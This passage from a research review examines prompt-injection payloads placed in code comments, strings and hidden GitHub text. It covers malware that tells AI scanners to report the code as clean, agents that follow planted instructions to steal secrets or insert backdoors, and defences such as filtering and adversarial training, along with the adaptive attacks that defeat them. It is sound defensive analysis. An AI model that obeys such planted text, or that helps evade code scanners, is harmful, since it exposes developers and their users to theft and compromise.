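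Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B appear in both studies, so newer models don't fully explain the difference in results. In *CodeCrash*, misleading comments lowered Llama's accuracy by about eight percentage points and Qwen's by about nine when the models answered directly. In Thornton's test, adversarial comments lowered Llama's detection rate by one point and raised Qwen's by two. But that test used only 100 programs, which gives each change a margin of error of about nine points, so Llama's true drop could still be eight points.

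Thornton suggests that models recognise vulnerabilities by familiar patterns, such as user input joined directly to a database query. A pattern like this may be visible in one line, but predicting a return value can take many steps, and a false comment could disrupt any of them. The *CodeCrash* results fit this idea: misleading hints lowered scores by 17.8 points on the more complex programming exercises and by 7.1 on the short functions. If this explanation is right, false comments could be more effective against flaws that take several steps to find. Thornton's programs contained few such flaws.

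To test the claim directly, researchers would use the same models, vulnerabilities and comments for both tasks, and give the attacker the same number of attempts. They would ask each model to write a function with and without the comment, then to check a finished insecure version with and without it. The difference between writing and checking would be

(*w*₁ − *w*₀) − (*d*₀ − *d*₁)

where *w* is the share of functions written insecurely, *d* is the share of flaws detected, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the comment. A clearly positive result would support Thornton's conclusion. The user's request would also need to be equally neutral in both tasks, because telling the model to follow the comments when writing, but to distrust them when checking, would create a difference by itself.

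## Have such payloads been found in real software?

Since June 2025, security companies have found text addressed to AI tools in several pieces of malware. The known examples use plain language, and nearly all of those in source code were meant to mislead models that check code, not models that write it. None of the companies has shown that the text helped a real attack succeed.

Several payloads have been found in real software, and researchers have published many demonstrations, but there is almost no evidence that a payload itself caused harm, for example by making a scanner pass a package it would otherwise have blocked. The payloads found so far show that somebody tried the method, and the demonstrations show that it can work under conditions the researchers chose.

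### Malware with text for AI scanners

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early case. In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The program contained a string that told any AI model reading it to report no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction and continued their analysis. The program looked like an unfinished experiment, since it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone.

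The next case was working malware. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on a package in npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, that posed as an extension of a popular code checker. When installed, it copies the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sends them to the attacker. Koi, the security company that analysed the package, also found a string that described the code as legitimate. No other part of the program uses this string, so it is a payload in a non-functional region in the strict sense.

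The package had 18,988 downloads by then, but that is little evidence of the string's effect. A security project had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package available. Vulnerability databases listed only the old version, so developers who installed a newer one got no warning. Koi doesn't know whether the string ever fooled a scanner. The string did help expose the package, because Koi's own scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools and flagged this one.

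By June 2026 attackers were also trying to stop AI tools from giving any verdict. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious JavaScript file that begins with a long comment written for this purpose. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave a real package with similar text to a range of AI tools. Some returned no analysis, while others flagged the malware.

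Cohen's test is a demonstration with a real payload and doesn't show that the package got past anyone's defences. That would also depend on what the surrounding software does when the model returns nothing. The package would get through a pipeline that treats a missing answer as a clean result, but not one that passes the file to a person or another tool. Cohen also points out that the package had warning signs a scanner could detect without a model, such as an install script in a package that supposedly held only type definitions.

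### GuardBreaker

ESET, another security company, found a similar comment in a 2026 attack on a target in Ukraine and named the technique GuardBreaker. The comment was in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in the attack. The script was meant to download and install a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. The attackers wanted the comment to make an AI model stop its analysis before it reached the malicious code.

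ESET doesn't report any test of whether the comment worked, or say whether the target used an AI scanner. In other recent attacks, the same group checked for programs that analysts use to examine malware, so the comment suggests that it now expects targets to use AI tools as a defence too. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, and the group may have included it without knowing whether any model would read it.

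ESET's main lesson for defenders is that no single model should have the authority to declare code safe. An organisation also needs to know which parts of a file its AI tool inspects and what happens when the tool refuses or fails to finish. ESET recommends further checks when the tool gives no answer.

### Cloudflare's scripts

Cloudflare went further than the other companies and measured how such comments affect a model's verdict. Its Workers service lets customers run scripts on its network, and it uses language models to help check those scripts for abuse. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), its threat team was investigating a surge of scripts that used Workers to relay internet traffic when, in March 2026, it found a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

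The team then took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive, inserted between 1 and 1,000 similar comments at random points, and asked seven models to judge each version. The team doesn't name the models, but describes three as leading models and four as faster and cheaper.

Twenty comments clearly misled one of the seven models, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. The changes for the other six ranged from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. The average detection rate barely changed, from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments it rose to 74.6%, because most of the models treated so much reassurance as suspicious. The experiment included no harmless scripts, so it doesn't show whether the comments would make the models more suspicious of those too.

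When comments made up less than 1% of a file, the models detected only 53.3% of the scripts, compared with 67.3% without comments. Cloudflare calls this range the "bypass zone" and suggests that a few subtle comments are best at evading detection.

But a given number of comments is a small share of a large file and a large share of a small one, and the models did badly on large files anyway:

| File size | Scripts | Detected without comments | Detected with 20 comments |
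|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each group by its number of scripts gives an overall detection rate of 66.8% without comments and 66.9% with 20 comments. For the 64 scripts larger than 100 KB, the rate was 51.5% even without comments, slightly below the rate in the supposed bypass zone. File size alone could therefore explain the drop. It could also explain much of the near-perfect detection that Cloudflare found where comments made up more than a quarter of the file, since those files must have been small.

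There may still be a real effect in the largest files, where detection fell by about five points. But attackers gained far more from the size of the files. Many of these files contained large, legitimate code libraries, and Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits. In some cases the model may never have received the malicious part.

Cloudflare advises defenders to remove comments before a model reads the code, and to keep the functional code when a file is too long. The second measure looks more important on these figures, because the models missed more than 80% of the largest scripts even without added comments. At 1,000 comments, two of the leading models sometimes gave garbled answers or refused, which would leave an automated system without a verdict, as in Cohen's test.

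The results broadly agree with Thornton's controlled test of code review, in which false reassurance made little difference on average.

### Hidden text on GitHub

All these finds came from companies that examined suspicious code, so they don't show how common such text is. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for hidden text and found 2,281 pieces addressed to AI, or about 16 per million items. They also found such text in the READMEs of 107 of the two million most popular repositories. The 43 attacks they replayed on coding agents, discussed earlier, came from this survey.

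Most of it was not hostile. Nakibly and Babo divide it into four uses:

| Use | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with it in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an AI tool writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 4 |

In the largest group, for example, an agent posts a hidden note to claim a task so that other agents don't work on it. People also use hidden text to ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese, or to tell contributors' agents not to fill in a section meant for humans. The total rate more than doubled between June and September 2026, mainly because more projects were coordinating their own agents, but attacks showed no clear trend.

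In this study, an attack is text intended to make an agent act against the interests of the party it works for. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for some other purpose, and eight were attempts to fake its verdict on an issue or pull request. Eleven of the 16 came from one account and were meant to make agents promote its repositories. Some of the attempts to steal secrets may have been security research, because they sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

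One case closely resembles the attacks on code-writing models. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent carry out feature requests from the bot's users. One request contained hidden instructions to add a secret reward for the requester and disguise it in the code. Complying would have put a backdoor in a live program, but Nakibly and Babo don't report whether the agent did.

The study didn't examine source files, so it is only indirect evidence about code comments. Nearly all the hidden text was in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display, whereas a comment in a source file is visible to anyone who opens the file.

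### What the replayed attacks show

The eight successful attacks, 19% of the total, all worked on OpenAI's small gpt-5.6-luna. None came from the account with the 11 near-identical requests, and excluding those requests would raise the rate to 25%. The model followed half of the attempts to fake a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, perhaps because adding a label to an issue looks like part of the agent's normal job. Projects often choose small, fast models for agents that read every new issue, so this model, the weakest in the test, may be fairly typical of those attackers reach.

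No attack succeeded against the other four models, but each model faced only 43 attacks, once each, so the true success rate against any of them could still be as high as about 7%.

Some models resisted by giving no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of the 43 cases, and in six even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. A missing answer is mostly a nuisance when an agent is sorting bug reports, but in a malware scanner it could be what the attacker wants, as in the GuardBreaker case.

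After the researchers removed all HTML comments, no model carried out an attack, which confirms that the hidden text had caused the eight successes. The result is weaker evidence for a defence, because every attack in the sample was in an HTML comment and so never reached the models. The test did not cover attacks written in visible text. Removing every HTML comment would also disable the far more numerous harmless uses, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what project members write.

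Their study measured attempts but not harm. In the replay, they used imitation tools and didn't contact the agents that the attackers had targeted. When they checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online, and any agent that opened the page could read them.

### When the model can act

Unlike a completion tool, an agent can run commands and edit files itself, so it may do harm before anyone reviews its work. The overview *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes how this happens. A developer imports outside material and gives the agent an ordinary task. The agent reads the material for background, mistakes an instruction in it for a project requirement, and carries it out with the developer's privileges.

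The attacker also needs less technical knowledge. Conventional malware follows fixed steps and may fail on a computer its author didn't anticipate. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the payload contained only an instruction for the agent to look for cloud passwords. When searching the whole disk proved too slow, the agent narrowed the search to the user's own folder without further instructions.

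Their tests used 314 payloads on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two widely used coding assistants, and recorded the commands that each assistant ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The tests used 2025 versions of the tools, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that newer ones have since replaced. The payloads were in rule files, which developers write to give an assistant instructions. Comments in someone else's code are not meant to instruct the assistant, so the rates probably overstate the danger from comments.

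The overview also lists a flaw in Copilot, disclosed in 2025, that let instructions hidden in source files make the assistant change its own settings and then run commands without asking for approval. It lists similar flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other tools. These disclosures show that attacks were possible, but the overview doesn't say that criminals used any of these flaws.

In the tests, some attacks still worked after the agent lost access to the command line, because it wrote the harmful command into a source file that the developer would later run. The agent then poses the same risk as a completion tool, except that it may change many files at once and the developer may check each change less carefully.

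Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 agent skills, which are instruction files that people share to teach agents new tasks. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined instructions to the agent with conventional malware. These skills show that attackers already write for agents as well as for scanners. But skills, like rule files, are meant to instruct the agent, so they don't count as non-functional regions.

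### Has anyone found an optimised payload?

In all of these cases, the attackers wrote their payloads in ordinary language rather than optimising them as ShadowCode and INSEC do. A few encoded the text to get past filters, but it still decoded to a plain instruction.

Google got similar results when it searched a public archive of billions of web pages for instructions to AI systems. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google's researchers describe mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, who weren't using the advanced methods described in recent research. But the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

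Attackers have practical reasons to prefer plain text. Anyone can write it in a minute, without a long search or a guess at which model the victim's scanner or assistant uses. An attacker who adds a comment to malware on the off chance that an AI tool will read it has little reason to compute an optimised payload.

Optimised payloads may also exist without anyone having recognised them. Google found that most of its matches were articles about prompt injection, and when Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub by keyword, 116 of 123 candidates were false positives. They therefore searched for hidden text of any kind, but language models and human reviewers then kept only text they understood as addressed to AI. They would probably have discarded a string of random-looking tokens. Such a string would be even harder to spot in malware, because attackers often fill their code with unreadable text to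 disguise what it does. Payloads delivered through a plug-in, like INSEC's, might never appear in a repository.

Known cases also overrepresent payloads that failed, because nobody would have reported one that fooled every scanner. A better search would test how a suspicious fragment affects a model instead of relying on its wording. Researchers could give a model the same file with and without the fragment, several times each, and check whether its answers changed. Doing this for every comment in a large collection of code would take a lot of computation, and nobody appears to have published such a search.

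## Which defences reduce the effect, and what do they cost?

A defender can clean the code before the model reads it, change how the model treats the code, or check the model's output. Filters that delete suspicious text have produced some of the largest measured reductions in the effect, but they can also remove text the model needs. Telling a model to distrust comments takes almost no effort, but it often fails once the attacker can revise the comment.

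### Deleting or damaging comments

The simplest defence is to delete every comment from the copy of the code that the model receives. This removes any payload in a comment, however the attacker found it. It stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay on coding agents, where all the payloads were in HTML comments.

Completion tools lose some quality when comments are removed. Jenko and colleagues replaced the comments in the HumanEval exercises with empty stubs and asked several models to fill in the missing lines. The models kept only 89.6% of their normal correctness, a loss similar to the one INSEC causes. The loss could be larger in everyday use. Each exercise lacked only one line, so the models could still infer what was needed from the rest of the function. But developers also write a comment and ask for the whole function below it, and removing that comment would remove their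 request.

Jenko and colleagues didn't measure how much deleting comments would help, though INSEC clearly can't work without its comment. The provider would have to delete it, because the malicious plug-in adds it just before the request leaves the developer's computer, too late for an earlier filter in the editor to catch.

Deleting comments leaves payloads in strings and dead code untouched. A tool can use the language's grammar to find comments and delete them safely, but the grammar doesn't show whether a string matters, and the string could be a database query, a file name or an error message. Dead code looks like any other code, and no tool can identify all of it. Yang and colleagues point out that deleting comments doesn't stop their attack from working through strings.

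A milder defence deletes random characters from the payload in steps of 5%. In tests, the attack still succeeded often with half of the characters gone. Its success rate eventually fell to the level without a payload, but a defender who doesn't know which comment holds the payload would have to delete more than half of the characters in every comment, which leaves little reason to keep the comments.

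For models that review code, Thornton measured how many vulnerabilities four commercial models found after a filter had deleted the comments:

| Model | With adversarial comments | After deleting comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% |

Thornton advises against deleting comments because weaker models lose helpful context. DeepSeek's result is weak evidence for this. Its detection rate after deletion was 89.0%, the same as on code that had no comments to begin with. Deletion only reversed the four-point rise that had come with the adversarial comments, and that rise was small enough to be due to chance.

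The gains are doubtful too, because the two columns cover different sets of trials. The first comes from at most 100 programs per model. The percentages in the second fit 290 trials per model, which probably means two kinds of comment on all 100 programs and the three elaborate kinds on the first 30. Each of those 30 programs would then count five times and each of the others twice. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 found all 30 flaws in the first group and 65 of the other 70 without any comments. On the larger set, that performance would give

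(30 × 5 + 65 × 2) / 290 = 96.6%

This is almost exactly the 96.9% that Thornton reports after deletion, so the apparent three-point gain may come entirely from the choice of programs.

### Filters that look for payloads

A more selective filter, often called purification, deletes only text that looks like a payload. Checking for unusual characters is not enough, because Jenko and colleagues' search for payloads worked just as well when they limited it to ASCII.

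Another option is to measure how surprising the text is. Perplexity does this using the probability *p* that a language model gives to each of the *n* tokens in a request:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ))

Rare tokens raise the perplexity, but a short payload has little effect on the average. If −log *p* averages 1 over a harmless request of 200 tokens, and an attacker adds five tokens with a value of 10 each, the average rises to 250 / 205 = 1.22 and the perplexity rises from 2.7 to 3.4. Two harmless files could easily differ by more than that.

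Jenko and colleagues tested a perplexity filter. At the threshold that best separated attacked from clean requests, the filter caught more than 89% of the attacked ones but rejected so many harmless programming tasks that correctness fell below 30% of its normal level. When they raised the threshold until the filter rejected no harmless requests, it caught no attacks.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, avoid the averaging problem by scoring each comment, string, name and suspicious block of code separately. Their filter has three stages:

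1. Fixed rules look for instruction-like phrases, invisible characters and prominent code that has little connection to the rest of the program.
2. A small local model measures how surprising the tokens in each fragment are, compared with harmless fragments of the same type. This stage is meant for optimised payloads.
3. The local model predicts the next token with and without a fragment. If removing the fragment changes the prediction a lot, the filter treats it as a payload, even if it reads naturally.

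The filter then deletes or neutralises the flagged fragments in the model's copy of the code and leaves the repository unchanged. Because the scoring uses a local model, the filter can protect a commercial model whose weights the defender doesn't have.

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter on six families of attack, including ShadowCode, INSEC and *XOXO*. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of payloads found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.80. It scored highest on INSEC (0.90) and reached 0.85 on ShadowCode. DePA, which measures perplexity line by line, averaged 0.51.

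Attack success rates fell on all three commercial models in the test:

| Model | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.1% | 8.3% |

These averages combine different attacks, so they don't show how many INSEC or ShadowCode payloads still worked. The filter also damaged some harmless code. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the pass rate fell by 6.2 percentage points to 89.9%. On samples from real repositories, exact matches fell from 100% to 67.3%. The starting value of 100% suggests that this test compared the filtered text with the original. If so, the filter altered about a third of the harmless samples.

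Cheng and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows its design and adapts to it, mainly to get past the third stage. They report AUROC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen payload higher than a randomly chosen harmless fragment. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

- Adding 20 surprising but harmless fragments, to use up the limited number of checks in the third stage, lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.74.
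- Rewriting the code around the payload to make it less surprising lowered the score to 0.66.
- Inserting several copies of the payload lowered it to 0.62. The third stage removes one fragment at a time, so the prediction barely changes while another copy remains.

The paper's text calls these values F1 scores, but 0.82 matches the AUROC reported elsewhere in the paper. The paper doesn't give the attack success rate after these adaptations, which would show how much protection remained. Removing all copies of a repeated comment at once might stop the third trick, though the attacker could then vary the wording.

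*ALIBI* tests a filter in which a separate language model checks comments against the visible code and deletes any that the code can't confirm. Fewer than 3% of the attack's final payloads got through. The filter is itself a language model that reads the payloads, but the attacker couldn't revise them to get past it in this test.

The paper doesn't report how many harmless comments the filter deleted. Many useful comments describe something outside the visible code, such as what a calling function guarantees, so the filter could delete many of them. The method also suits code review better than completion, because when a function hasn't been written yet, there is no code to check its comment against.

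### Telling the model what to distrust

A defender can leave the comments in place and tell the model to treat them as untrusted. Thornton gave five commercial models a sceptical prompt that did this for comments and docstrings and told the models to judge only the code that runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models found 14 flaws in the uncommented code that they missed when adversarial comments were added, compared with four with the sceptical prompt.

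A third prompt made the models follow a fixed procedure, tracing data from where it enters the program to where it is used. This left ten such misses. Thornton suggests the procedure made it harder for the models to notice unexpected problems, such as errors that depend on timing.

The drop from 14 misses to four is encouraging, but the counts are small. With the ordinary prompt, the models also found 13 flaws that they had missed before the adversarial comments were added, so some of the 14 misses were probably random variation.

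In *ALIBI*, where the attacker could revise the comments, a similar instruction was much less effective. The attack succeeded against the four vulnerability checkers in 42.3% to 99.0% of cases, compared with 91.2% to 100% without the instruction. The instruction helped only one checker much. The checkers often repeated that comments were untrusted but still used the false claim in their reasoning.

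In the same study, a fixed, generic comment succeeded in only 2.6% to 17.3% of cases even with no defence in place. A test that uses fixed comments, like Thornton's, can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

*ALIBI* also tested a defence in which each checker first analyses the code without comments in a separate run, then receives that analysis along with the commented code. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for one checker and about 50% for two others. It was still 96.2% for the last, a system in which several models debate the verdict, because the comment could still overturn the first analysis during the debate.

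To defend code completion against INSEC, Jenko and colleagues put a comment asking for secure code above the attack's payload. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate fell from 76% to 62%, still far above the 22% without an attack. The attacker hadn't prepared for this comment and could search for a new payload with it in place.

Spotlighting is a more systematic version of the same idea. The assistant marks text from outside sources, for example with delimiters or labels, and instructs the model to treat it as data. This would distinguish a comment in an imported library from one by the developer, which ordinary contexts don't do. Munir and colleagues, who didn't test spotlighting, think it can complement other defences but is unlikely to restore the missing boundary by itself.

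Marking untrusted text also depends on knowing where the text came from. An assistant can easily mark a file it just retrieved from the internet, but it may have no way to recognise a snippet the developer pasted into her own file last month.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Developers can also train the model to make this distinction. With the instruction hierarchy, a model learns to follow more privileged instructions, such as those from the assistant's maker, when they conflict with text from a less trusted source. Thornton suggests this may help explain why current models resisted the adversarial comments, but didn't test that explanation.

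StruQ and SecAlign are more specific methods. StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and filters those tokens out of the data so that an attacker can't imitate them. It then trains the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data. In a coding example, the real instruction might be to finish a function that stores passwords, and the planted one to use an outdated hash function. The right answer, *y*₊, uses a secure hash, and the wrong answer, *y*₋, uses the outdated one.

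According to *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), StruQ trains the model to make the right answer more likely by minimising

*L* = −Σ log π(*y*₊ | *x*)

where *x* is the whole input and π is the model. SecAlign also makes the wrong answer less likely:

*L* = −Σ log σ(β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)])

Here π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss for one example is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of the wrong one, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

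Both methods do well against attacks that people write by hand. StruQ lowers the success rate of known ones to nearly 0%, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports, and Thornton cites a similar result for SecAlign with no loss of usefulness. Attackers who adapt to the defences do much better:

- GCG, the gradient search on which ShadowCode builds, succeeded against StruQ in about 60% of cases, according to *May I have your Attention?*.
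- *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which mostly got past the defences by imitating system-level prompts. The paper concludes that StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for larger models, offer essentially no protection against such an attacker.
- *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that both methods teach models to recognise the style of the training attacks. It describes an attack that avoids this style by rewriting the planted instruction as a story in the past tense, without commands.

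*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this kind of defensive training to refusals of harmless requests, less reasoning and worse results on ordinary inputs.

None of these results concern planted code comments, and no published study appears to have tested StruQ or SecAlign on them. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of defences lists neither as designed for code generation. Applying them to code completion would be awkward, because the developer's own comments are in the same file and are supposed to guide the model. A model that ignored every instruction in the file would resist a planted TODO comment but would also ignore the developer's instructions. The assistant would need to separate trusted from untrusted text within the file, which is also the problem with spotlighting.

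Training a model to ignore commands in data doesn't necessarily keep it from being misled by false claims, such as a comment saying that the input is already safe.

### Training against optimised payloads

*The Attacker Moves Second* attributes the failures of trained defences to fixed or weak training attacks. Research on image models found that robustness requires adversarial training of a stricter kind, with a new attack computed against the current model throughout training:

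minimise over θ: average over *x* of max over *s* of *L*(θ, *x*, *s*)

The inner step finds the payload *s* that does the most harm to the model with weights θ, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that harm.

Training code models on adversarial payloads would take a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes on a single graphics card to compute one payload for CodeGemma-2b, a small model. At 30 minutes each, computing a new payload for each of 10,000 training examples would take 5,000 hours. A faster search would reduce that time, but a model trained against weaker payloads might still fail against stronger ones.

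Developers would also have to decide which parts of the code to include, because a model trained only on payloads in comments might remain vulnerable to payloads in strings or variable names. There appears to be no published test of this kind of training on a current code-writing model.

### Screening the code that comes out

Screening the output works in the same way wherever the payload was, because it checks the code that the model has written.

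Munir and colleagues ran three screens on the completions that their comments had made vulnerable. One was the Python checker Bandit, another traced user input to sensitive operations, and the third asked Phi-3, a small language model, for a verdict:

| Screen | Vulnerable completions missed |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6–79.3% |
| Tracing user input | 67.9–68.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.0–32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6–25.5% |

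The study gives two values because the screens are also among the five automatic detectors used to label completions as vulnerable. The lower value uses all five detectors as the reference. The higher value excludes the screen under test, so that its own findings aren't part of the reference. Neither value counts a vulnerability as missed if none of the reference detectors flagged it.

On average, 85% of the completions under attack were vulnerable. If the three screens together miss 21.6% of these, about 18% of all completions would still be vulnerable and unflagged. Munir and colleagues don't report how often the screens flag secure code, so the extra work for developers is unknown. Adding screens could catch more vulnerable code, but each would probably add false alarms.

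Phi-3's result may also be too favourable. The code-writing models had instructions to remove the TODO comments from their answers, so Phi-3 probably judged code without the payload. In a real project, the comment might still be in the file and could mislead the judge as well. Deleting comments before this check would have little downside, because the code is already finished.

Jenko and colleagues caution against relying on static analysis in practice. In their evaluation they knew which weakness to look for in each task, while a company scanning its code has to look for every kind of weakness at once. They cite research showing that teams rarely configure static analysis tools properly and that the warnings often explain too little. An attacker could also choose a weakness that the tools don't recognise, as CodeBreaker did.

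### Giving a reviewer more evidence

Static analysis can also help a model review code. Thornton added the findings of static analysis tools to the prompt and asked the model to verify each one. With this defence, the four commercial models found 96.9% of the flaws on average, the best result among the four defences in the study.

The test favours this defence in several ways. Thornton had confirmed beforehand that static analysis could detect every flaw, so a useful hint was available for every program. The hints named the flaw, so the study's keyword scoring could credit a model for repeating a hint that it then rejected. The results also leave out false alarms, which static analysis often produces.

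Two other defences also seemed to help:

- Reviewing each program twice, with and without comments, and keeping every flaw found either time gave a detection rate of 96.1%. It doubles the cost, and it can only add false alarms to those from a single review.
- Scanning comments with about 30 patterns and warning the model about suspicious ones gave a rate of 95.1%. The scan costs little.

As with deletion, the larger set of trials makes these rates look better than the baseline of about 93%. This is clearest for the warnings, which, according to the paper, recovered none of the flaws that the models had missed with adversarial comments, even though the detection rate was higher than the baseline.

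Static analysis probably helps, since it gives the model evidence that doesn't depend on the comments, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It recovered 27 of the 57 missed flaws, compared with 20 for double review and 17 for deletion. Counting recovered flaws might have been a fairer measure, but the published detection rates imply only about 27 misses for these four models, so it is unclear where the 57 come from.

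### Limiting repeated queries

A provider could also make payloads harder for attackers to find. Jenko and colleagues suggest cutting off users whose requests look like an optimisation search, and warning developers when the same string appears unusually often in their requests, but they tested neither measure.

INSEC's search should be fairly easy to spot because each round requests at least 1,280 completions on the same few tasks, with 64 completions for each of 20 new comments. An attacker could try to avoid detection by spreading the requests over many accounts or reusing a payload made for an open model. *ALIBI* needed only about 30 queries to fool each of its four checkers in roughly 90% of cases, and a plain comment needs none.

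The warning about repeated strings is better suited to INSEC, because its plug-in adds the same comment to every request. Licence notices and standard file headers also repeat, so the provider would have to exclude them. The attacker could try to evade the warning by alternating between several payloads.

### The defences compared

The table covers defences with published measurements and those that researchers have only proposed for code. An adaptive attacker can change the payload in response to the defence.

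| Defence | Regions covered | Measured benefit | Cost | Adaptive attacker tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting random characters (Yang and colleagues) | Wherever applied; tested on the payload | Attack still strong with half the characters gone | Unreadable comments | No |
| Deleting comments before completion (Jenko and colleagues) | Comments | Not measured | About 10% of correctness | No |
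| Deleting comments before review (Thornton) | Comments | Detection changed by −4 to +4 points, on different sets of trials | Possible loss of context | No |
| ASCII-only filter (Jenko and colleagues) | All text | None against a new search | Not measured | Yes |
| Perplexity filter (Jenko and colleagues) | Whole request | Caught over 89% of attacked requests | Over 70% of correctness | No |
| Three-stage filter (Cheng and colleagues) | Comments, strings, names, suspicious code | Attack success fell from 18–27% to 6–8% | 6.2 points on MBPP | Yes; AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62–0.74 |
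| Deleting comments the code can't confirm (*ALIBI*) | Comments | Under 3% of payloads got through | Not measured | No |
| Sceptical prompt (Thornton) | Comments, docstrings | Misses linked to comments fell from 14 to 4 | False alarms not measured | No |
| Prompt to distrust comments (*ALIBI*) | Comments, docstrings | Large for one checker of four | Not measured | Yes; 42–99% success |
| Comment asking for secure code (Jenko and colleagues) | No specific region | Vulnerability rate fell from 76% to 62% | Not measured | No |
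| Spotlighting, instruction hierarchy | Text the assistant can identify as untrusted | Not measured on planted comments | Marking sources or retraining | Not on planted comments |
| StruQ, SecAlign | Text marked as data | Near 0% success for handwritten attacks, not on code | Retraining, refusals of harmless requests | Yes, outside code; both failed |
| Three output screens (Munir and colleagues) | Any, through the code produced | Caught 75–78% of vulnerable completions | False alarms not measured | No |
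| Static-analysis findings for reviewers (Thornton) | Live code | 96.9% detection | False alarms not measured | No |
| Limits on repeated queries (Jenko and colleagues) | Any, if the search queries the provider | Not measured | Not measured | No |
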